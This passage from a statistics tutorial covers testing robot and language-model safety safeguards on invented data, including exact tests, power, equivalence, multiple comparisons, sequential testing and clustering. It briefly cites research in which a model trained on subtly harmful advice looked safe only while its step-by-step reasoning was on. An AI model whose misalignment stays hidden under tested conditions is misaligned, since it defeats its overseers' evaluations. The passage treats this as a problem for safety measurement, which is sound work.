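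Barnard's test fixes only the number of trials for each system. It assumes that both systems share the same true rate and adds up the probabilities of all possible pairs of counts at least as extreme as the observed pair. It repeats this for every possible shared rate, and the largest sum is the p-value. For the pan scenario, the largest sum is 0.04, at a shared rate of about 50%. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.065.

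The interval for the pan scenario also excludes zero, so two of the three methods narrowly show an improvement. The evidence is borderline, and calling it "significant" or "not significant" hides this. Evaluators should choose the test before they see the counts, because running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value produces extra false positives.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison for small samples, partly because it directly gives the probability that one system is better. If all violation rates are assumed equally likely at the start, the probability that the safeguard lowered the rate in the scissors scenario is about 93.5%. Most people would find this easier to use than a p-value of 0.24. But it depends on the starting assumption. An evaluator who had seen many safeguards fail would reasonably start from a more sceptical assumption and get a lower probability.

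### When trials come in matched pairs

Evaluators can often run both systems from the same starting arrangement, with the knife, the child and the robot in the same places, so that each baseline trial is paired with a trial of the system with the safeguard. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which exactly one system broke the rule, since the other pairs don't favour either system. If the safeguard has no effect, the violation in each pair used is equally likely to have come from either system.

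The two totals aren't enough for this test. In the pan scenario, where 8 baseline and 2 safeguarded trials were violations, the pairs could have lined up in three ways:

| Pairs where both broke the rule | Only the baseline did | Only the safeguarded robot did | McNemar's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |

The evidence is strongest in the first row, where the safeguard prevented six violations and caused none. In the last row, it prevented eight and caused two. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only "8 of 20 against 2 of 20", so evaluators who pair their trials should publish all four counts.

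Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise because a starting arrangement that is difficult for one system tends to be difficult for the other. Bowyer and colleagues point out that pairing can make the comparison less precise if the arrangements that are difficult for one system are easy for the other. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, estimates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference between two policies. The number needed depends on how often the two policies' outcomes differ within a pair. By the standard formula, 57 pairs are enough if outcomes differ in 30% of pairs, but about 96 are needed if they differ in half.

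Pairing is useful only when the paired trials start from the same conditions. Fan and colleagues fixed the starting conditions so that policies in the same group faced identical tasks, which makes paired tests possible within a group. Their kitchen policies form two groups with different starting conditions, so the researchers treat comparisons between the groups as unpaired. Simulated trials are much easier to pair than physical ones because a person can't, for example, put a heap of laundry back in exactly the same shape.

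### When there are no violations

A robot that breaks no rules in 20 trials may still break them fairly often. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of 20 clean trials is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5% when p is 13.9%. Any higher rate would produce 20 clean trials less than 5% of the time, so 13.9% is a 95% upper bound on the violation rate.

For larger numbers of trials, the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives nearly the same answer. With 20 trials it gives 15%, which is slightly too high, and with 300 it gives 1%, which is almost exact. To show that violations happen less than once in 1,000 trials, an evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a violation.

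Published bounds for the same result can differ because some authors use the upper end of a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% instead of 5% on that side. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, report that 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%, or a failure rate as high as 16.8%. The one-sided calculation gives a maximum failure rate of 14%. Either bound is fine if the paper states which one it uses.

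A reduction can also fail to reach significance because the baseline had too few violations. With 20 trials on each side, the baseline needs at least 5 violations for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05, even if the safeguarded robot has none (5 against 0 gives 0.047, and 4 against 0 gives 0.11). In scenarios 6 to 10 of the invented data, the baseline had 4 violations or fewer, so even a perfect safeguard would not have produced a significant reduction.

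### How many trials are enough?

Evaluators can avoid such hopeless tests by calculating the number of trials in advance. They need to decide on the baseline rate they expect, the smallest improvement worth detecting, the significance cut-off and the power. For a cut-off of 0.05 and 80% power, the usual formula for the number of trials per system is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²,

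where a and b are the two true rates and m is their average. The 1.96 comes from the cut-off and the 0.84 from the power. For rates of 0.6 and 0.7, the first term in the brackets is 1.32 and the second is 0.56. Their sum squared is 3.56, and dividing by 0.01 gives 356 trials per system, the same figure that Gao and colleagues report.

Small improvements take many trials to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of trials. The number also depends on the baseline rate. To detect a halving of violations, an evaluator needs about 42 trials per system if the baseline rate is 60%, about 200 if it is 20%, and about 4,700 if it is 1%. In the drawer scenario, detecting a true fall from 15% to 10% would take about 685 trials per system, and the invented experiment had 20.

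This is a serious problem for safety work because the worst violations are usually rare. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) describes a hypothetical model whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after further training. By the same formula, a study would need about 4,000 answers from each version to detect that change reliably.

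Many labs set trial numbers by convention instead. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a team at the Toyota Research Institute that runs each policy 50 times per task on physical robots and 200 times in simulation, in random order and without the evaluators knowing which policy is running. The survey notes that the team didn't derive these numbers from a power calculation. With a baseline rate of 50%, 50 trials of each policy can reliably detect a fall to about 23%, and 200 can detect a fall to about 36%. Many real improvements are smaller than these.

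### "Not significant" does not mean "no difference"

Snyder and colleagues tested a robot policy called Octo on the task of putting a carrot on a plate. Octo succeeded in 68 of 100 trials when distracting objects were rare and 59 of 100 when they were more common. None of the tests they tried found a significant difference. They stress that this doesn't show the distractors were harmless. If the true rates were 68% and 59%, they estimate that a reliable answer would take about 500 trials in each condition, ten times what robotics labs usually run.

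In the dishwasher scenario, the robot had 2 violations in 20 trials with the safeguard and 2 in 20 without it, so the observed difference is zero and the p-value is 1. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from a 21-percentage-point improvement to a 21-point deterioration, so these results don't show that the safeguard has no effect in this scenario.

Treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect is more dangerous when the effect is a possible harm. In the laundry scenario, violations beside a sleeping baby rose from 0 to 3, with a p-value of 0.23, and the data are compatible with a rise of 36 points. A report might still truthfully say that the safeguard "caused no significant increase in violations in any scenario", which would reassure many readers.

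An equivalence test is the right way to support a claim of no meaningful difference. The evaluator decides in advance on a margin, the size of difference that would matter, say 5 points in either direction. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is larger than this margin, so the evidence has to rule out a large difference instead of just failing to find one. The evaluator either runs a one-sided test at each end of the margin or checks whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it.

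For the dishwasher scenario, the 90% interval is about −17 to +17 points, which extends well beyond a 5-point margin. If the true rate were 10% on both sides, the evaluator would need about 620 trials per side to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that margin.

A non-inferiority test checks only one side of the margin. It suits a claim such as "the new version is not more dangerous than the old one by more than 5 points", where an improvement would be welcome. With the same rates and margin, it takes about 445 trials for each version. It can also check that a safeguard hasn't cut task success by more than an acceptable amount.

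An equivalence result has to be read together with its margin, because almost any two systems count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. The acceptable margin also depends on the harm, since a 5-point rise in knife injuries is much more serious than a 5-point rise in spilled water. Choosing the margin after seeing the data defeats the purpose of the test.

Kaplan applies these ideas to language models whose behaviour may change with further training. He fixes the equivalence bounds in advance and states how large a change each "no change" result could have missed. He also compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. A noticeable difference between them means the test is picking up noise.

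One of his experiments shows that a finding of "no change" may apply only to the conditions tested. He trained a model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. When he switched the reasoning off, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, which no number of extra trials with the reasoning on would have revealed.

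### Testing ten scenarios at once

Running ten tests raises the probability of at least one false positive. If the safeguard had no effect in any scenario and each test had a 5% false positive rate, that probability would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Fisher's test has a false positive rate below 5% when counts are small, so the actual probability would be lower. If every true violation rate were 10%, it would be about 11%, still more than twice the intended 5%.

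The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With ten scenarios, a p-value has to be 0.005 or lower to count as significant. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive, known as the family-wise error rate, at 5% or less. Only the knife scenario, with a p-value of 0.002, meets the corrected cut-off.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cut-off. The knife scenario's p-value is below its cut-off, but the boiling-water scenario's p-value of 0.014 is above its cut-off of 0.0056, so only the knife result is significant.

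Evaluators can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they declare significant. In the usual procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, they sort the p-values in the same way and find the highest rank k whose p-value is no more than k/10 of the chosen rate. They then declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. At a rate of 5%, only the knife scenario passes again. At 10%, the cut-off for the second rank is 0.02, so the boiling-water scenario passes too.

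A family-wise correction makes sense when a company wants to publish a claim that its safeguard works in a particular scenario. False discovery rate control is better for deciding which scenarios to test further, since a few false leads are acceptable if it finds more real ones. Pooling the ten scenarios into a single test avoids the correction, but the result doesn't show where the safeguard helped.

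Whether a correction for multiple tests is necessary depends on the claim. Snyder and colleagues compared two robot policies on three simulated tasks and wanted to show that one was better on all of them. They tested each task at 0.01 and used Bonferroni to keep the overall error rate to 0.03. Testing each task at 0.03 would have given the same protection, because if the policy is no better on some task, a false claim about all three requires a false positive on that task.

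Showing that a safeguard works in every scenario is hard because the test in each one has to be significant. With ten independent tests that each have 80% power, all ten would be significant only about 11% of the time, even if the safeguard helped in every scenario.

Corrections also make harm harder to detect. A strict cut-off reduces the risk of announcing an improvement that isn't real, but in the laundry scenario it would mostly increase the risk of missing possible harm from the safeguard. An increase from zero to three violations beside a baby should lead to more trials, whatever the corrected p-value.

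### Stopping when the result looks good

If an evaluator sees the p-value of 0.065 in the pan scenario, runs another 20 trials on each side and tests again, the chance of a false positive rises. When a single test has a 5% false positive rate, two equally spaced tests raise the rate to about 8%, five to 14% and ten to 19%. Someone who kept adding trials and retesting without limit would eventually get a significant result for a useless safeguard. In Snyder and colleagues' simulations, repeating Barnard's test as results arrived pushed the false positive rate above its limit.

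The usual tests are valid only if the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance and tests once. This wastes trials when one system is obviously better after a dozen. Sequential tests account for repeated checks, so the evaluator can test after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test called STEP for comparing two robots on yes-or-no outcomes. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials and an overall false positive rate, and STEP divides that rate evenly among the possible stopping points. With a 5% rate and a maximum of 500 trials per robot, each step can add up to 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a false positive. Before the experiment starts, a computer works out which pairs of counts justify stopping at each step without exceeding the allowed rate, checking cases where the two robots have equal success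 rates. The evaluator then compares the running counts with this list and either stops or continues.

In a towel-folding task, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials each, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen beforehand. It needed more trials for harder comparisons. In the three simulated tasks above, it stopped after 36, 131 and 225 trials per policy, or 392 in total, compared with 1,500 for a fixed design of 500 per task. The two other sequential tests needed 554 and 578. The paper's reported saving of "up to 32%" is relative to those two tests, so the saving over a fixed number of trials can be much larger.

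Yes-or-no outcomes throw away information. A robot that almost finishes a task and one that never moves both count as failures. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential testing to graded scores with a method called N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (new system's score − baseline's score),

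where scores run from 0 to 1 and ξ, also between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If the new system is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare the new system better when the stake reaches 20, with a false positive rate of at most 5%.

The pan scenario shows that a test that can be stopped at any time needs more data to reach a conclusion. If a safe trial scores 1, a violation scores 0, and the bet stays at 0.5, each pair in which only the baseline broke the rule multiplies the stake by 1.5. Six such pairs, with none in the other direction, bring the stake to 1.5⁶, or 11.4. That isn't enough to stop, although McNemar's test on the same pairs gives a p-value of 0.03. N-SCORE adjusts the bet as data arrive to reduce the extra data needed.

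If the new system is no better, the method limits the probability of declaring it better to 5%. The paper's formal theorem reverses this guarantee, stating that once the test has declared the new system better, the probability that it is no better is at most 5%. The same confusion leads people to misread p-values.

Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to recorded trials from the Toyota Research Institute, which gave partial credit based on how many subtasks the robot finished. On five simulated tasks, N-SCORE needed 598 of 2,000 trials, while STEP, using only success and failure, needed 1,280. On physical robots, N-SCORE needed 286 of 500 trials and STEP needed 376. In an apple-cutting task, 50 trials per policy weren't enough for any of the success-or-failure tests to reach a decision, but 29 were enough with graded scores.

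The same approach could work for safety if evaluators grade violations by severity. Fan and colleagues give each run a score from 0 to 1 for its worst violation. When the contact limit is 200 newtons, a force of 201 newtons scores close to 0 and any force above 400 newtons scores 1. If a safeguard makes violations much less severe, a test on this score would usually need fewer trials than a test on violation counts. But a lower average score doesn't show that violations have become less frequent, because average severity can fall while the number of violations rises.

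Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the improvement, because the test stops when the counts happen to favour the new system strongly. An evaluator who needs to know how much a safeguard helps, not just whether it does, should keep running trials or use an interval designed for sequential data.

Developers often have several versions of a safeguard to compare. Six versions make 15 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction would lower the cut-off for each pair to 0.0033. AnyRank, the method from Badithela and colleagues, makes this correction less strict by passing the error allowance from each settled comparison to those still undecided, a generalisation of Holm's method. It runs more trials of the versions involved in undecided comparisons. Once it has ranked A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C without further trials.

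Badithela and colleagues report that AnyRank needs up to 50% fewer trials on physical robots than existing methods with the same kind of error guarantee. Evaluators can give it a provisional ranking, for instance from a simulator, to decide which comparisons start with the largest error allowances. A bad provisional ranking wastes trials but doesn't raise the chance of a wrong final ranking, as long as the evaluators fix those allowances before the first trial.

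## Combining scenarios without overstating the evidence

When the ten invented scenarios are tested one at a time, most of the results are inconclusive. Pooling them gives a p-value below 0.0001, but the 200 trials on each side of the comparison cover only ten situations. If the robot's camera can't see a child standing behind the worktop, the robot will probably fail most of the 20 knife trials for that reason, and the later failures add almost no evidence about how it handles scissors or candles.

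Evaluators have to choose a unit of analysis, meaning what they count as one independent piece of evidence. Whether that should be the trial or the scenario depends on the claim.

### Two analyses of the same data

With the trial as the unit of analysis, the average reduction is 15 points, with the standard error of 3.7 and the 95% interval of about 8 to 22 points calculated earlier. This gives z = 4.0.

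With the scenario as the unit, the data are just ten reductions: 50, 40, 30, 20, 15, 10, 5, 0, −5 and −15 points. Their average is also 15. Their standard deviation, which measures their spread around that average, is 20.4 points, so the standard error is 20.4/√10, or 6.5 points. Dividing the average by its standard error gives t = 2.32. The evaluator compares this with the t-distribution, which allows for how roughly ten numbers estimate the standard deviation. With ten reductions (9 degrees of freedom), a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. The interval runs from 0.4 to 29.6 points, and the p-value is about 0.045.

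The trial-level analysis supports the claim about the average. If the evaluator ran the same ten scenarios again, violations would almost certainly fall again. The standard error of 3.7 is slightly too large for this purpose, because the pooled formula treats differences in difficulty between scenarios as noise. Calculating the uncertainty within each scenario and then combining the ten results gives 3.5.

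The scenario-level analysis estimates the average reduction across the population of household situations that the ten tested scenarios came from, which includes new scenarios. Its interval barely excludes zero. Even a clear result would apply only to the average, and the safeguard could still increase violations in some new scenarios, so neither analysis supports the scenario-by-scenario claim.

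Using the trial-level test for a claim about new scenarios produces too many false positives. Suppose the safeguard had no effect on average across all household scenarios, but its effect varied between scenarios as much as in the invented data. The average over ten scenarios would have a true standard error of about 6.5 points, but the test would use 3.7. The test would then give a significant result about 26% of the time instead of 5%. With 100 trials per scenario on each side, this would rise to about 56%, because adding trials shrinks the standard error used in the test but barely changes the true one.

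### Four tests on ten differences

The t-test is one of several ways to analyse the ten differences:

| Test | What it uses from each scenario | What it assumes if the safeguard does nothing | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | Size and direction of the change | The differences follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution centred on zero | 0.045 |
| Permutation test | Size and direction | Each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign | 0.059 |
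| Wilcoxon's signed-rank test | Rank of the size, and direction | The same | 0.059 |
| Sign test | Direction only | Each scenario that changes is equally likely to improve or get worse | 0.18 |

The sign test drops the tied dishwasher scenario, which leaves seven improvements and two deteriorations. Under the null hypothesis, the nine remaining scenarios can go up or down in 512 equally likely patterns, and at least seven go in the same direction in 92 of these (18%).

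Wilcoxon's test ranks the nine changes from smallest to largest, with tied changes sharing a rank. The two scenarios that got worse have ranks of 1.5 and 4.5, which add up to 6 out of a possible 45. A split at least this uneven occurs in 30 of the 512 patterns.

The permutation test keeps the actual sizes of the differences. If the safeguard made no difference, swapping the labels "with" and "without" in any scenario would give an equally likely result. Ten differences have 1,024 possible patterns of signs, of which 60 produce an average of at least 15 points in either direction. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library for comparing language models that lists every pattern for up to 12 items and uses a random sample of patterns for larger sets.

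The Wilcoxon and permutation p-values match by coincidence. The t-test gives a slightly lower value because it assumes a smooth bell-shaped distribution, while the permutation p-value can take only certain values. With these ten sizes, the permutation p-value can be 0.035 or 0.059 but nothing in between. All three results reflect the same borderline evidence.

The sign test's result differs more from the others because it discards the most information, counting a 50-point fall in knife violations the same as a 5-point fall in drawer violations. It also tests a different claim, that the safeguard improves more scenarios than it worsens. A company advertising a safeguard that "helps in most situations" needs this test, and the result here gives that claim little support. The other three tests are more useful for judging the total amount of harm, which depends on the size of each change.

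Leaving out one scenario at a time shows how much the conclusion depends on each one. Dropping the laundry scenario lowers the t-test's p-value to 0.018. Dropping any one of the seven scenarios that improved, including the drawer scenario with its single prevented violation, raises the p-value above 0.05.

### Clustered and paired standard errors

Language-model evaluations have the same structure, with test questions in place of scenarios. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. If the n questions are independent, the standard error of the average score is

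√(variance of the scores / n).

Many tests draw their questions in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for this:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (independent) + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different scores sᵢ and sⱼ from the same cluster. When scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. The extra term would be close to zero if scores within a cluster were unrelated, while each cluster would count as a single observation if all its scores were identical.

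In the invented data, the baseline violation rate of 25% has a standard error of 3.1 points if the 200 trials are independent, and 6.1 points under the clustered formula. The clustered standard error is larger because some scenarios are much more dangerous than others, so a different set of ten could have had a quite different baseline rate.

Pairing usually removes much of that uncertainty from a comparison, as it does for matched trials within one scenario. Miller recommends subtracting the two scores question by question and then using the differences as the data:

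SE (paired) = √(variance of the differences / n).

An equivalent formula shows where the gain comes from:

SE² (paired) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B),

where r is the correlation between the two systems' scores across questions. The more they agree about which questions are hard, the more the last term removes. In one of Miller's worked examples, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, which makes the standard error about 18% smaller at no extra cost.

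The invented safeguard is an exception because it brought nearly every scenario to the same 10% rate. The safeguarded rates no longer reflect how dangerous each scenario was. Their correlation with the rates before the safeguard is zero, so pairing does not change the standard error of the difference, which stays at 6.5 points.

Now suppose that another safeguard cut the violation rate in every scenario by 60%, from 60% to 24% in the knife scenario, from 50% to 20% with boiling water, and so on. The average rate would still fall from 25% to 10%. Treating the two sets of ten rates as unrelated would give a standard error of 6.9 points. Pairing the rates by scenario and subtracting first would give 3.8 points, because this removes the differences in difficulty between scenarios and leaves only the differences in how much the safeguard helped.

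For clusters of paired results, Miller combines the two ideas:

SE (paired, clustered) = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of T²),

where T is the total, within one cluster, of each difference minus the average difference. Applied to the 200 pairs of trials in the invented data, this gives 6.1 points, a little less than the 6.5 from the t-test. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the interval would run from 3 to 27 points and the p-value would be 0.014.

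That is too optimistic. The formula relies on having many clusters, and Miller's real examples have between 250 and 1,045. With only ten, it slightly underestimates the spread, and the multiplier of 1.96 does not account for the uncertainty in that estimate. Chandrahas's library also offers a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters instead of single observations. On the ten scenario differences, this would also produce a standard error of about 6.1. The t-test is safer for a set this small.

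### How much another trial is worth

The design effect measures how much clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. For clusters of equal size, it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of trials per cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would carry the same information.

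For the reduction in the invented data, ρ is about 0.1. With 20 trials per scenario, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or about 3, so for a claim about new scenarios, the 200 trials on each side provide only as much information as about 67 independent ones. No matter how many trials are run per scenario, each scenario can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent trials, or about ten here.

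Miller calculated naive and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM translates each of 250 mathematics questions into other languages. The last column applies the design effect to his figures:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
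|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but is equivalent to far fewer independent questions. Robot evaluators can also overcount by treating related scenarios as independent, like someone who counts each translation of an MGSM question separately. Carrying a knife past a child in a red shirt and past a child in a blue shirt are probably two versions of one scenario. Counting them as two would bring back the overconfidence that scenario-level analysis was meant to remove. If ten scenarios all take place in two kitchens, they may need to be clustered by kitchen.

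The variance of an average has two parts. One comes from which scenarios the evaluator happened to draw, and the other from chance within each scenario. Repeating trials reduces only the second part. In the invented data, the approximate standard error of the average reduction is

√((290 + 2,530/m) / k),

where k is the number of scenarios and m is the number of trials per scenario on each side. The 290 is the estimated variance of the true effect between scenarios, in squared percentage points, and the 2,530 is the chance variation in a single pair of trials. The formula makes it possible to compare designs before running them:

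| Scenarios | Trials per scenario, each side | Total trials, each side | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.8 |

Spreading the original 200 trials over 20 scenarios gives a more precise estimate for new scenarios than running 20,000 trials in ten. However, an evaluator who runs one trial per scenario learns almost nothing about any particular scenario, and new scenarios usually take longer to set up than repeats. If setting up a scenario takes as long as running ten pairs of trials, the most efficient number of pairs per scenario here is about nine.

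Miller's sample-size formula leads to the same conclusion. To detect a true average reduction of 5 points with 80% power, an evaluator would need about 130 scenarios like these, with 20 trials per scenario on each side. Even with unlimited trials per scenario, the evaluator would need about 90 scenarios.

Miller advises against removing chance variation by setting a language model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, to zero. Doing so changes the system under test and can increase the variance between questions. He describes a true-or-false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature, the model always answers a question correctly if that chance was above one half and always fails otherwise. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the same questions does not reduce it. A robot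 simulator that replays one fixed random seed could cause the same problem.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* applies this reasoning to robot hands handling unfamiliar objects. It proposes that the precision of a claim about unseen objects should depend on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. For a first check, it recommends 20 objects with 5 trials each, which gives a margin of roughly 20 points either way. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 93 objects. Running all 100 trials on a single object would measure the success rate to within 10 points, but only for that object.

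These figures are cautious because they treat each object as one yes-or-no result, which is accurate only if the hand always succeeds with some objects and always fails with the others. If success rates were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, 20 objects with 5 trials each would give a margin of about 15 points, and about 45 objects would reduce it to 10. Even by this looser standard, much of the published evidence is limited. The survey found 40 papers that state how many unseen objects they tested, and half of them used ten or fewer.

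### Are the scenarios a sample?

The scenario-level analysis depends on treating the ten scenarios as a sample from a larger set. The psychologist Herbert H. Clark made the best-known case for doing so in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Suppose a researcher finds that people recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. A test that considers only variation between people shows that new people would probably respond in the same way to those 40 words, but another 40 words might give a different result. The fallacy is to treat the words as a "fixed effect", meaning the only words of interest, and then generalise to all nouns and verbs.

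Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) trace the idea to earlier work by Coleman in 1964 and describe Clark's solution, which requires an effect to hold up against both kinds of variation. In its simplest form, the researcher runs one test across participants, giving a statistic F1, and another across items, giving F2. These combine into

min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2),

which is always smaller than either. For a comparison of two conditions, F is the square of t. Suppose an evaluator had tried the invented safeguard on twelve different robots and found F1 = 9 across the robots. The scenarios give F2 = 2.32², or 5.4. Each is significant separately, but min F′ is 3.4, which isn't. The evidence that the safeguard would help a new robot in a new scenario is weaker than the evidence for either generalisation alone.

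*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) reported simulations in which using F1 or F2 alone produced, in extreme cases, at least ten times the intended number of false positives. In the same simulations, min F′ was very conservative when items differed little or when the effect varied little between participants. Mixed models have since become the usual way to handle both kinds of variation at once.

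Running many trials doesn't make up for having few scenarios. Mitterer (2022), in *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, discusses an experiment in which more than 250,000 people received emails and were less likely to answer senders whose names suggested a Black identity. The experiment used only 10 names. The original researchers repeated their analysis leaving out one name at a time, but Mitterer argues that a model that includes the variation between names is a better check. His criticism doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

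Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) argued in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"* that researchers had misunderstood Clark's point. In seminar slides on the debate, Schuurman (2011) summarises the objection that researchers often don't choose items at random, but match them across the two conditions for difficulty or rotate them so that each item appears in both. This removes most of the bias that worried Clark, and Schuurman concludes that a test across participants is then enough.

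When robot evaluators run every scenario both with and without the safeguard, the baseline can't look worse just because it got harder scenarios. But the safeguard may still help more in some scenarios than in others. In the invented data, that variation accounts for most of the 6.5-point standard error, so the balanced design doesn't justify using the smaller standard error of 3.7 points for a claim about new scenarios.

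Clark's argument has less force when the list of scenarios is complete. A warehouse robot might perform only six routines, or a regulator might require a vehicle to pass a fixed set of manoeuvres. The scenarios tested are then the whole population, so the trial-level analysis with the scenarios held fixed is correct. The robot will still meet different lighting, floors and people within each routine, so the trials need to vary those conditions.

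Most safety benchmarks fall between these cases because someone chose the scenarios by hand and the published claim extends beyond them. The scenario-level interval then describes a hypothetical population of scenarios that the same person might have chosen in the same way. It is still preferable to the trial-level interval because it includes the observed variation between scenarios, but it can't correct for scenarios picked to suit the safeguard. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, a paper on experiments with spoken words, discusses the choice of test items in the context of the many decisions that can produce false positives.

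Even a sensible-sounding rule for choosing scenarios can bias the result. An evaluator might drop the plate and laundry scenarios from the invented data because the baseline robot never broke a rule in them. The average reduction would rise from 15 points to 21, and the t-test's p-value would fall from 0.045 to about 0.011. But a scenario with no baseline violations can only stay the same or get worse, so this rule excludes only scenarios that show harm or no change. A better procedure is to list the kinds of situation the robot will face, draw scenarios from that list at random, and keep all of them in the analysis.

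## Using regression to see whether the effect varies

Across the ten invented scenarios, the change in violations ranges from a 50-point fall to a 15-point rise. With 20 trials on each side, some of that spread must be chance. To help work out how much, an evaluator can fit one regression model in which the safeguard has the same effect in every scenario and another in which its effect varies, then check whether the second fits enough better to justify its extra complexity.

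### Building the model in steps

Logistic regression describes a violation rate p by its log-odds, or logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 25% has −1.10 and a rate of 10% has −2.20. Log-odds can take any value, so the model can add up effects without predicting a rate below 0% or above 100%. The evaluator converts log-odds x back to a rate by calculating 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

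The simplest model contains only the safeguard:

logit(p) = a + b × safeguard,

where "safeguard" is 0 for baseline trials and 1 for safeguarded ones. In the invented data, a is −1.10, the log-odds of the 25% baseline rate. The coefficient b, the change in log-odds that comes with the safeguard, also happens to be −1.10. Adding the two gives −2.20, or 10%. Raising e to the power of b gives 0.33, the odds ratio from the pooled counts, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.59. This model adds nothing to the pooled comparison except a different scale.

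The next model gives each scenario s its own baseline:

logit(p) = aₛ + b × safeguard.

Now b compares trials within the same scenario. It is −1.18, with a standard error of 0.30, which gives an odds ratio of 0.31. The odds ratio has changed slightly even though every scenario had the same number of trials on each side. Within-scenario and pooled odds ratios are different quantities when baselines differ between scenarios, so two papers can report different odds ratios for the same data and both be correct.

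The model still has only one b, which forces the same odds ratio on every scenario. Converting its predictions back to rates shows what that does:

| Scenario (invented data) | Observed rates, without and with safeguard | Rates predicted with one shared odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Knife past a child | 60%, 10% | 48%, 22% |
| Drawer near fingers | 15%, 10% | 18%, 7% |
| Laundry beside a baby | 0%, 15% | 11%, 4% |

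The model's predicted rates average 25% and 10% over the ten scenarios, which match the observed averages. But it predicts a 7-point drop in the laundry scenario, where violations rose. A single odds ratio can correspond to a 26-point drop in one scenario and a 7-point drop in another.

For the same reason, readers can infer little about the number of violations from a published odds ratio unless they know the baseline. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a multilingual safety test of language models that use software tools, reports that the odds of a violation were 11.5 times as high with a neutral prompt as with a prompt that stressed ethics. At that ratio, a model that broke rules 1% of the time with the ethical prompt would break them about 10% of the time with the neutral one, and a model that started at 20% would rise to about 74%.

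The third model adds an interaction, a term that lets the safeguard's effect differ by scenario:

logit(p) = aₛ + b × safeguard + dₛ × safeguard.

One scenario serves as the reference, with d set to zero. If that is the knife scenario, b is its log odds ratio, −2.60. The drawer scenario has a d of +2.14, so its log odds ratio is −2.60 + 2.14 = −0.46. Each scenario's d is therefore the difference, in log-odds, between the safeguard's effect there and its effect in the reference scenario.

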